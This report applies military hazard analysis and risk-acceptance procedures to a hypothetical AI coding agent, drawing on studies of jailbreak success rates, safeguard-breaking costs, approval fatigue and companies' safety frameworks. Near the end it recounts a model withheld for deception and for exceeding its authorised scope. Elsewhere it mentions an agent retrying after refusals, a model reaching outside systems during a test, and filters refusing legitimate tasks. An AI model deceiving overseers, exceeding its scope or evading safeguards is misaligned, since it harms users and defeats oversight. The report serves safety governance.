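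O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about dual-use biology (research that can help or harm) from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter took out 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models performed much worse on topics related to biological threats and about as well as unfiltered models on everything else. Their performance on the threat-related topics stayed low through 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words), more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

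Developers can also filter single tokens, which spares the harmless parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For filtering whole documents, the fraction was only about 1/30. The effect grew with model size.

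These results come close to elimination, and ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but the knowledge is cheap to restore. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with and without viral proteins in the data, then measured how much retraining would restore the lost performance. Even for their largest model, it took no more than about $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost less than $100, provided the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it.

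The coding agent's weights stay on the developer's servers, so customers can't retrain it this way. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, and the agent can search the internet. Filtering therefore lowers the probability, but not to level F. It may also be a poor fit for hazard C, because programmers need to know how software fails in order to fix it. None of the three studies tried to remove knowledge about computer security.

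### Refusals and filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal training directly with filters. It tested several versions of the protection on a sample of attacks from a programme that paid people to break Anthropic's safeguards.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a filter on inputs | 2% |
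| Refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

The first figure is surprisingly low for an unprotected model, probably because many testers had altered their questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. A second test used only attacks that had worked on an unprotected model, including kinds that were not in the filters' training data. Of these, 86% succeeded against a model with only refusal training, and fewer than 5% succeeded after the team added filters. In both tests, the filters accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks.

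Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested later filters from the same company. Paid testers had found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the older system. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the newest, after some 1,736 hours of work. The failure rate fell by almost three-quarters, but one failure is very little to go on. At the old rate, testers would have expected 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been:

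(1 + 3.7) × e^(−3.7) ≈ 0.12

Filters no better than the old ones would produce a result this good about 12% of the time. The new filters are probably better, but this test isn't enough to confirm it.

Outside tests give less favorable results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. That chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

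A rate of 1.4% sounds reassuring until someone tries more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could be higher.

### Warnings, monitoring and policies

Developers often rely on users to approve risky actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without showing its effect on the files. Such reports can't establish how often approval fails, because they leave out the approvals that went well.

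*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that experienced users of one coding agent turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often, so automatic approval isn't always a sign of carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. It suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone. Customers could then focus on the few actions that can't be undone.

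Another way to spare them is to approve everything automatically inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

There is much less public evidence on monitoring. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that current evaluations concentrate on the model's own safeguards and leave out some others, including access controls and monitoring after release. This gap matters because monitoring is most useful against someone who tries many times. In the example above, closing the account after five attempts instead of allowing all 50 would cut the attacker's chance of success from 51% to about 7%. The attacker could open another account, so a test should measure how quickly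 the developer notices. Usage policies won't stop an attacker, but they give the developer grounds to close the account.

### What counts as verification

A lower risk rating is only a target until engineers have checked that each mitigation is in place and works. The new rating must use the same scales and exposure as the first, or the two aren't comparable.

A safeguard can work when tested alone but fail in the finished product. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, one tester seemed to have defeated the filters completely. The cause was an error in how the team had connected the filters to the model, which tests of the filters alone would have missed. Developers therefore need to test the product that customers will use. GovAI recommends reporting results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards in different products.

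Checking that a safeguard works is harder when the adversary adapts. A filter that stops 1,000 known attacks may fail against the next new one. The result also depends on who attacks the filter. None of Cunningham and colleagues' paid testers fully broke an intermediate version of the filters, but experts outside the programme did.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, across a range of harmful requests. Requiring unbreakable safeguards would therefore fail all of them, and it is more informative to measure the effort needed to get past the safeguards. AISI found that getting past the biological safeguards took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models.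 It also varied widely by topic, from about five hours for biological misuse to ten minutes for other harmful content, so a developer can't use the biology figure in the hazard table's row for cyberattacks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to break each of four models reliably. The estimate for the least resistant model was $58. FAR.AI found no reliable method for breaking the two most resistant models and estimated that it would cost more than $14,000, but warned that this "is not a certificate of safety". The estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, so an expert might spend less.

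None of these measures converts directly into a probability letter. A price of $14,000 would deter someone merely curious, but hardly a group planning another NotPetya. The threat analysis has to estimate how many attackers would pay and how many would use a weaker model instead. Refusal rates are even less suitable on their own, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers 19 models, argues that the refusal rate ranks them wrongly.

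Verification results also need a date, because a model's refusals can change after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 expert-written questions. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Over the three months it took to finish the work, refusals by one released model rose by almost 30%, while two others began to refuse less.

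A useful test for hazard C would involve people who know how the safeguards work and can change their approach after each failure. The hazard log should record whether they succeeded, what they achieved, how long they spent and which version they attacked.

### When a mitigation causes harm

The Department of Defense warns that a measure designed for one discipline may create hazards in another. Filters, for example, can block legitimate use. Sharma and colleagues' prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version raised the model's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues' newest filters refused 0.05% of traffic. If filters stopped the coding agent's sessions at these rates, they would interrupt 440,000, 3,800 and 500 sessions a day, respectively.

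Even 500 could matter, because a filter that stops the agent halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old one, some in the new one and some in neither. The mitigation for hazard C would then be a causal factor for hazard A. The developer should add this to the log and, where it can, let the agent reach a safe stopping point before the session ends. Other measures have similar side effects. Backup copies preserve private records that the customer wanted to delete, and monitoring exposes customers' code to the developer.

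Safeguards can also block legitimate users. In SecureBio's test, almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave agents research tasks instead of questions and found a much worse balance. Across 16 configurations, agents refused between 7% and 74% of legitimate tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks with a concealed danger. The legitimate tasks came from published research and used language similar to that of dangerous work, which probably explains much of the difference.

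Security engineers who test their own company's defences have the same problem, because their requests look like an attacker's. A filter that stops more defenders than attackers could increase the total risk. GovAI proposes giving vetted biology researchers looser restrictions with closer oversight, and the developer of the coding agent could do the same for security staff.

### As low as reasonably practicable

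In British safety law, mitigation is enough when the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test dates back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 judgment about a death in a coal mine.

The Department of Defense asks a programme to bring risk down to the "lowest acceptable level" that its budget, timetable and performance needs allow. This is weaker than ALARP, because a programme can stop reducing risk when it runs out of money or time. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", without mentioning cost. This standard could be stricter or laxer than ALARP, depending on who decides what is sufficient.

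Suppose copying customers' files before each session would cost the developer $5 million a year. The estimate from the older version's record and the clean tests was about 19 data losses a day. If one in 100 of those losses costs $3 million, there would be about 70 such losses a year, costing $210 million in total, and the developer clearly has to pay for the copies. If the true rate is a thousand times lower, the copies would save $210,000 a year and cost 24 times as much, so the developer could argue that their cost is out of proportion to the savings.

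The current evidence is consistent with both answers. But under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), the developer bears the burden of proof, so not knowing the rate does not justify leaving the measure out.

Under ALARP, British regulators normally expect at least established good practice, without a new calculation each time. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard built only from defences that AI developers already use. A company would struggle to argue that a filter is impracticable if a competitor already runs the same kind on every request. Such a standard would bring developers with the weakest defences up to the level of their peers, though that level may still leave too much risk.

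### New ratings for the three hazards

| | A: damaged data | B: unauthorised entry | C: help with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measures | A copy before each session, a separate program that checks the copy, and read-only access to anything it can't copy | A sandbox, with outside connections only to approved addresses | Filters, quick suspension of accounts, and identity checks for advanced security work |
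| Initial rating | 2A, High | 1D, Serious | 1C, High |
| Rating until the checks are complete | 2A, High | 1D, Serious | 1C, High |
| Target | 2C, Serious | 1D, Serious, with less uncertainty | 1D, Serious |

The rule on unfinished software analysis could still make any of these High.

**Hazard A.** Suppose one copy in 1,000 is missing or unusable, and the checking program overlooks one bad copy in 100. If these failures are independent, one wrongful deletion in 100,000 becomes permanent. The clean tests were consistent with up to five multimillion-dollar losses a day, or 1,825 a year. The measures would reduce this to 0.018 a year, which is level B. Starting from 70 losses a year gives 0.0007, which is level D. The target, level C, lies between these results. Severity stays at 2 because a loss that gets past both measures is as large as before.

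By the rule of three, the developer could support these two failure rates with 3,000 restorations that all succeed and 300 deliberately spoiled copies that the program catches every time. These tests would take a few days because engineers can trigger a safeguard on purpose instead of waiting for the agent to make a mistake. Testing the agent alone would take more than a billion clean sessions. The engineers would also have to rule out a shared cause of failure, such as a software update that breaks both safeguards. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which an approver judges each command before its effects become final. That system also depends on trusting its snapshots and its container.

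**Hazard B.** OpenAI took similar measures in August 2026, after one of its models had reached outside systems during a test. It tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The coding agent stays at level D, because level E would mean less than one fatal break-in in a million years of service, which no test could show. The present evidence still allows level C, but good evidence could rule it out.

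The developer could get some of that evidence from a simulation like Anthropic's. If the agent makes 3,000 attempts to leave the sandbox and none succeeds, the sandbox probably fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. The simulations need to vary because an agent may look for other routes. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that tried another approach after several refusals. Someone also has to inspect the live service's network connections.

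**Hazard C.** Filters and suspensions make a successful attack less likely but no less damaging, so severity stays at 1. The Codex analysis mistakenly lowered the severity of its weapons hazard instead of the likelihood. Level D requires a likelihood below 0.1% a year, and the initial estimate was 0.1% to 1%, so the measures may have to prevent nine attacks in ten. Most of the published figures concern chemical and biological weapons, but FAR.AI also tested cyberattacks, and the weakest model in those tests cost only $24 to break.

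To claim 1D, the developer would need results from expert testers on cyber requests, the share of testers' accounts that monitoring closed before the testers succeeded, and an estimate from the threat analysis of how many real attackers would persist. It can collect the first two before release. The third will remain a judgement, so the developer should record 1C in the log as the current rating and 1D as a target.

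## Accepting the risk and deciding on release

In the coding agent's log, damaged data and help with an attack are still High risks, and unauthorised entry is still a Serious risk. Someone now has to decide whether to expose the public to these risks. In a US defence programme, the decision-maker's rank depends on the risk level.

| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Who must agree first |
|---|---|---|
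| High | The acquisition executive, the top official for buying equipment in a military service or agency | The users' representative |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | The users' representative |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | Nobody |

Since March 2007, the Department of Defense has required an official to sign for a risk before any exposure to the hazard. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, the standard requires the risk to be defined as it stands "at the time of the acceptance decision". An official therefore can't sign for hazard A at its target of 2C while it is still logged as 2A.

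The Department gave users a formal say because they, unlike the officials who buy the system, will be near it when something goes wrong. The users' representative speaks for the people who operate and maintain the system, and can block acceptance of a Serious or High risk by refusing to agree. Commanders separately accept the risks of how they use the system in operations.

An AI developer could divide responsibility with its customers in a similar way, accepting the risk from the agent itself while each customer accepts the risk from the permissions it grants. That seems fair for hazard A, where the customer loses its own data. But a customer can't accept the risk of hazard B on behalf of a hospital it has never dealt with.

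The developer could also copy the three ranks, but everyone who held them would work for the same company. In a defence programme, the contractor builds the system, the government accepts the risk and the users agree to it. A developer that sells to the public builds the system and accepts the risk itself, without the users' agreement.

### Who could agree on the public's behalf

A stand-in for the public would have to represent the people at risk and be able to refuse.

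A government is the obvious candidate, and in June 2026 the US government took on part of the role. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 and gave access only to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). But the officials decided who could use the model, not whether the remaining risk to everyone else was acceptable. A government may also want the model for its own agencies or its country's companies to stay ahead.

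OpenAI went along with the arrangement but said that it should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, which quotes this statement, also describes an executive order from the same month. The order set up a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government 30 days ahead. That could give officials enough time to object, but developers can ignore the objection because the process is voluntary.

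Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be able to decide from inside the company whether to accept the risk. The Trust chooses members of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They are probably better placed than Anthropic's executives to weigh harm to strangers, but the public did not choose them. Outside evaluators such as METR know more about the models than most officials do, but they have no public mandate either.

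Since no candidate fits all three of the coding agent's hazards, the developer could name a different representative for each. Business customers could choose a representative for hazard A. A national cybersecurity agency could speak for the organisations that hazard B might affect, and government threat analysts could do so for hazard C. Even if the developer kept the final decision, it would have to record any representative's refusal and explain why it went ahead anyway.

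### How four frameworks assign the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company decides whether the catastrophic risks from its models are worth taking. The table compares the July 2026 version with two other company policies and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

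| Framework | What the developer rates | What counts as acceptable | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The catastrophic risk that remains after mitigation, for each threat and overall | Risk that the benefits justify | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, the board and the Trust; sometimes outside reviewers |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, then the safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The board, which can reverse a decision |
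| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Whether a model has reached a critical capability level, then the case for its safety | A safety case that the company finds adequate | An internal governance body | Nobody outside the company has a veto |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Risk within tiers that the developer has defined, with a safety margin | The developer | The EU's AI Office, which receives the developer's assessment |

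In all four cases the developer sets the limit on acceptable risk and judges whether its own model is within it. Only the EU arrangement is backed by an outsider with legal power, because the AI Act allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. That power is useful, but it differs from the agreement of a users' representative, which a programme must have before it exposes anyone to the risk.

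Anthropic's policy comes closest to the military rule that someone of higher rank must accept a higher risk. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a decision that depends heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models create anyway. Whether their approval is needed therefore depends on the kind of argument rather than the size of the risk. If the two executives thought that very large benefits justified a high risk, without comparing it with the risk from other companies' models, they could approve it alone.

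The main dispute about the policy is over the marginal argument. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing its own risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. That could well be true, but every developer can say the same. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only lower the chance from 5% to 4%, but if all five continue for that reason, it stays at 5%.

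Anthropic tries to limit the problem by making conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will match or exceed those protections. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

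In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says it thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the policy's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What the 2025 review found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most of the companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors, since adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would have earned a score of 54%.

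The gap was widest in governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision. The median score was 20%, while a company combining the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Most companies scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

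These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. The reviewers based their benchmark on a risk management framework that three of them helped write, so a company with a different but reasonable approach could lose marks. The review also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Still, the finding about governance is hard to dismiss, because a company can name a risk officer or set up an audit without solving any open scientific problem.

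The law may even encourage vague wording. The same review notes that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to act "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that promises to stop at a stated level of risk.

### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report that assesses its models together. The second came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is 186 pages long.

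Anthropic's policy requires each report to cover at least four threat models, meaning specific ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- **Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.** A model gives substantial help to people with basic technical training.
- **New kinds of chemical and biological weapons.** A model replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need.
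- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** An AI system with wide access, for example inside an AI company, carries out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** AI does the work of top research teams, and progress becomes fast enough to threaten international security.

Anthropic states the level of each risk in words. It raised its estimate for misaligned AI from "very low" in February to "low" in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading, reports that the rating for known weapons also got worse, though neither rating went above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which can't measure how much further the models' abilities go. In a hazard log, the analyst would record that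 uncertainty as a wider range of probability letters.

The rating for known weapons changed because of a mistake. Anthropic first released models with filters that block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the filters weren't running on contractors' 133 million conversations with the models. Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months, and the February report came out during that time, so part of the protection behind its rating was missing. In PHA terms, Anthropic had accepted a target as if it were a residual risk.

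The next table compares what a reader can learn from a hazard log and from a Risk Report.

| Question | Hazard log | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | One row for each mishap, including ones that hurt a single person | A few catastrophic threats |
| How likely is it? | A letter for a stated exposure | A word such as "low", with the reasoning |
| How much depends on the mitigations? | A rating before them and another after them | The risk that remains after them |
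| What is the total risk? | Nothing, unless the analyst adds a row for it | An overall assessment |
| Why go ahead? | A signature | An argument that the benefits justify the risk |
| What has gone wrong since last time? | Changes to individual entries | A public account of changed or failed safeguards |

None of the coding agent's three hazards would need its own entry in a Risk Report. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so a lost database or one patient's death is too small to qualify. A cyberattack that costs $10 billion isn't among the four threats the report must cover. A break-in by the agent might appear, but only as evidence about misalignment. Anthropic handles smaller harms through its usage policy and other research, so a reader who wants to know about all the risks has to read those alongside the Risk Report.

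A hazard log would have been more likely to reveal the missing filters, because the developer has to check that each mitigation in the log is in place for every route to the model. The log would only have helped, though, if someone had listed contractors as a route.

The Risk Report explains its reasoning better than a log entry such as 1C, which doesn't show an official which arguments the analyst considered and rejected. Anthropic also has to review its past decisions, including cases where it changed or abandoned a safeguard it had described. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was sceptical of these reports at first but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had voluntarily revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. He made this conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers can't check.

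The timing also differs from the military procedure, in which the Department of Defense would want a signature before the first day of use. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If it uses such a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. By then, staff may have been running the model for weeks.

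### Who reviews the report

Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see nearly everything and publish their criticisms, including any disagreement about what Anthropic removed.

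The outside reviewers can't stop a release, and their comments may come too late to influence it. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes that the outside reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust begin their own reviews.

METR has already tried this kind of work in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one part of the February report. The reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and they got answers to more than two dozen questions. They had much better access than the public, but they still depended on what the company chose to record and answer. In an Anthropic pilot in 2025, METR and an internal team had also seen the missing text and commented on whether it should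 stay secret.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. If a model has reached a critical capability level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before making the model generally available. Anthropic has moved in the same direction, and now asks for a strong argument instead of setting fixed lists of future controls.

A PHA tells the analyst which hazards need an argument. The safety case then connects the evidence to a claim that someone can dispute. For hazard A, it could look like this:

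- **Main claim:** in a year of public use, the chance that the agent permanently destroys records worth several million dollars is below 2%.
  - A usable copy exists before any deletion. *Evidence: 3,000 successful restorations.*
  - A separate program blocks the deletion if the copy is bad. *Evidence: 300 spoiled copies, all caught.*
  - The agent can't change anything that it can't copy. *Evidence: an inspection of its permissions.*
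  - No single fault defeats both safeguards. *Evidence: a review of the software they share.*

A reader can see that if the last claim is false, the main claim fails too. A hazard log might record only the letter C, which would hide this weakness.

Safety cases for frontier models typically use three kinds of argument, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes as inability, control and alignment. An inability argument holds that the model lacks the dangerous skill. It would have worked for Codex and a weapons system, but it can't work for an agent that deletes files as part of its job. A control argument holds that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the skill, and the case above is mostly of this kind. An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm, which is the hardest claim to support while models can recognise tests.

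The method's main weakness is that the people doing the analysis know which conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe, so they missed the danger that destroyed it. A developer with a launch date faces the same temptation to assume its model is safe. It could reduce that temptation by paying a separate team to write the best case against release and giving both documents to whoever approves the launch.

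### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier that day. The public explanation comes from press statements by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond a user's request without checking back.

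Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting the actions it had taken.

In early August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Fortune (2026) describes a two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development for safety reasons. OpenAI restarted its paused training run on 28 August and then released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards.

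In August, OpenAI responded to a model's capabilities by adding protection until it was willing to release the model. The problem in September was a model's behaviour. A policy that relies on capability thresholds probably wouldn't have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model can become less careful about its limits while its abilities stay the same. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Less than a month later, it had a newer model that was worse at this. A developer therefore can't assume that the old version's rating applies to a new one.

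Both faults would affect several rows of the coding agent's log. An agent that exceeds its scope is more likely to delete the wrong records or enter someone else's system. An analyst would have to raise the likelihood of hazards A and B and give less credit for customers' confirmation, because that confirmation depends on accurate reports.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the experts mostly welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the public information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford said that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what its two measures meant, and warned that training a model to do better on the same tests might not remove the underlying problem.

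Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI has a threshold and that this model did not meet it, but not what the threshold is. Doing worse than the previous model is a sensible warning sign and easy to test for. But this test makes the previous model the standard, whether or not anyone has shown that its risk was acceptable.

### When the developer signs for itself

The halt is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but developers still have a conflict of interest because they earn money from a release while strangers may bear much of the harm. Barez and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield drew similar conclusions from the episode. Barez asked for independent oversight, and Newman-Griffis asked for government-led regulation.

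Some of Anthropic's internal rules are meant to make a bad decision harder to hide. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full. Staff can report violations anonymously, and they can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. These rules help most when an employee already knows something is wrong, and do less about a mistake everyone shares, such as the missing filters.

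An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access like an employee's. They could read the hazard log while the team is still filling it in, ask why a rating changed from C to D, and check whether a filter is running on every route. A reviewer who gets the finished report can only question what is in it. However, an embedded assessor may come to depend on the company for access, income or friendships. Anthropic already rules out reviewers whose success depends entirely on companies like itself, and the same rule would suit embedded assessors. If the assessor's contract lets the company remove findings from a report or delay it until after the launch, the assessor can inform managers but not the public.

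State laws can go further by requiring an independent audit. An audit's value depends on what the auditor has to assess. Anthropic's policy includes a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. A company could pass such a review by holding every required meeting and still release a dangerous model. To audit the decision itself, the auditor would have to judge whether the evidence supported the rating. A hazard log would make that much easier, because the auditor could compare the date of each test with the dates of the signature and the first customer's access.

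Neither remedy shows how much risk is worth taking. To decide that, the developer has to state the benefits, which the hazard log has no column for. If each of the coding agent's 365 million sessions a year saves a customer ten minutes, worth $5, the total benefit is about $1.8 billion a year. The next table compares this with the expected yearly cost of two of the hazards, assuming each large data loss costs $3 million.

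| Hazard | Basis | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, without copies | Best estimate of 70 large losses a year | $210 million |
| A, without copies | Upper bound of 1,825 large losses a year | $5.5 billion |
| A, with copies and a checking program | Upper bound of 0.018 large losses a year | About $55,000 |
| C, before mitigation | $10 billion at 0.1% to 1% a year | $10 million to $100 million |

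The clean tests can't rule out that the agent does more harm than good if it is released without the copies. The copies cost $5 million a year and make hazard A almost negligible in the comparison. The important decision is therefore whether to pay for the copies as well as whether to release the agent.

The figures for hazard C, though small beside $1.8 billion, need more caution because they rest on an assumed share of past attacks, and a worse attack than NotPetya would cost more. Customers get nearly all the benefit while the public bears the losses, so a favourable total doesn't mean that the people at risk would agree to the release. The developer's revenue shouldn't count as a separate benefit, because customers pay it out of their gain.

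### The decision on the example release

On the current ratings, the developer's chief executive would have to sign for hazards A and C before a full public release, and also for hazard B if the rule on unfinished software analysis raises it to High. All three hazards need the agreement of a stand-in. Signing for hazard A would be hard to justify, since a few days of testing could show whether the copies work.

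The developer could instead ask for permission to run a limited release, which counts as a separate event with its own ratings. For example, it could offer the agent for a year to customers whose identity it has checked, with a limit of 10,000 sessions a day across all customers, and start only after the tests of the copies succeed.

| | A: damaged data | B: unauthorised entry | C: help with an attack |
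|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for the limited release | 2D, Medium | 1D, Serious | 1D, Serious, if the threat analysts support it |
| Basis | Tested copies and a hundredth of the sessions | Sandbox tests and judgement | Identity checks, filter tests and judgement |
| Who signs | The product manager | A senior executive | A senior executive |
| Who must agree | Nobody | The cybersecurity agency | The government's threat analysts |

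With a hundredth of the sessions, the upper bound for hazard A falls from 0.018 large losses a year to 0.00018, which is level D. The software rule applies here too, so the developer would have to finish analyzing the copying and checking programs before using the Medium rating.

A developer could abuse this method by splitting a full launch into 100 small ones and having someone junior sign for each. To prevent that, the record should state the limit of 10,000 sessions a day and keep a separate row for the total risk across all releases. The signatures then cover only the limited release, and the developer needs new ones before raising the limit.

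## Keeping the analysis valid after release

The signatures on the coding agent's limited release cover one version of the agent and one group of customers. The developer will probably want to change that version within weeks. Military systems also change in service, and the last of the Department of Defense's eight elements is about keeping the hazard log accurate for as long as the system exists.

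### What the standard requires after fielding

Once a system is in operational use, the Department of Defense requires procedures that keep safety staff aware of changes to the system, its users and its missions. It suggests including safety staff in configuration control, the process for approving design changes, so that they can ask which hazards a change would affect before anyone makes it.

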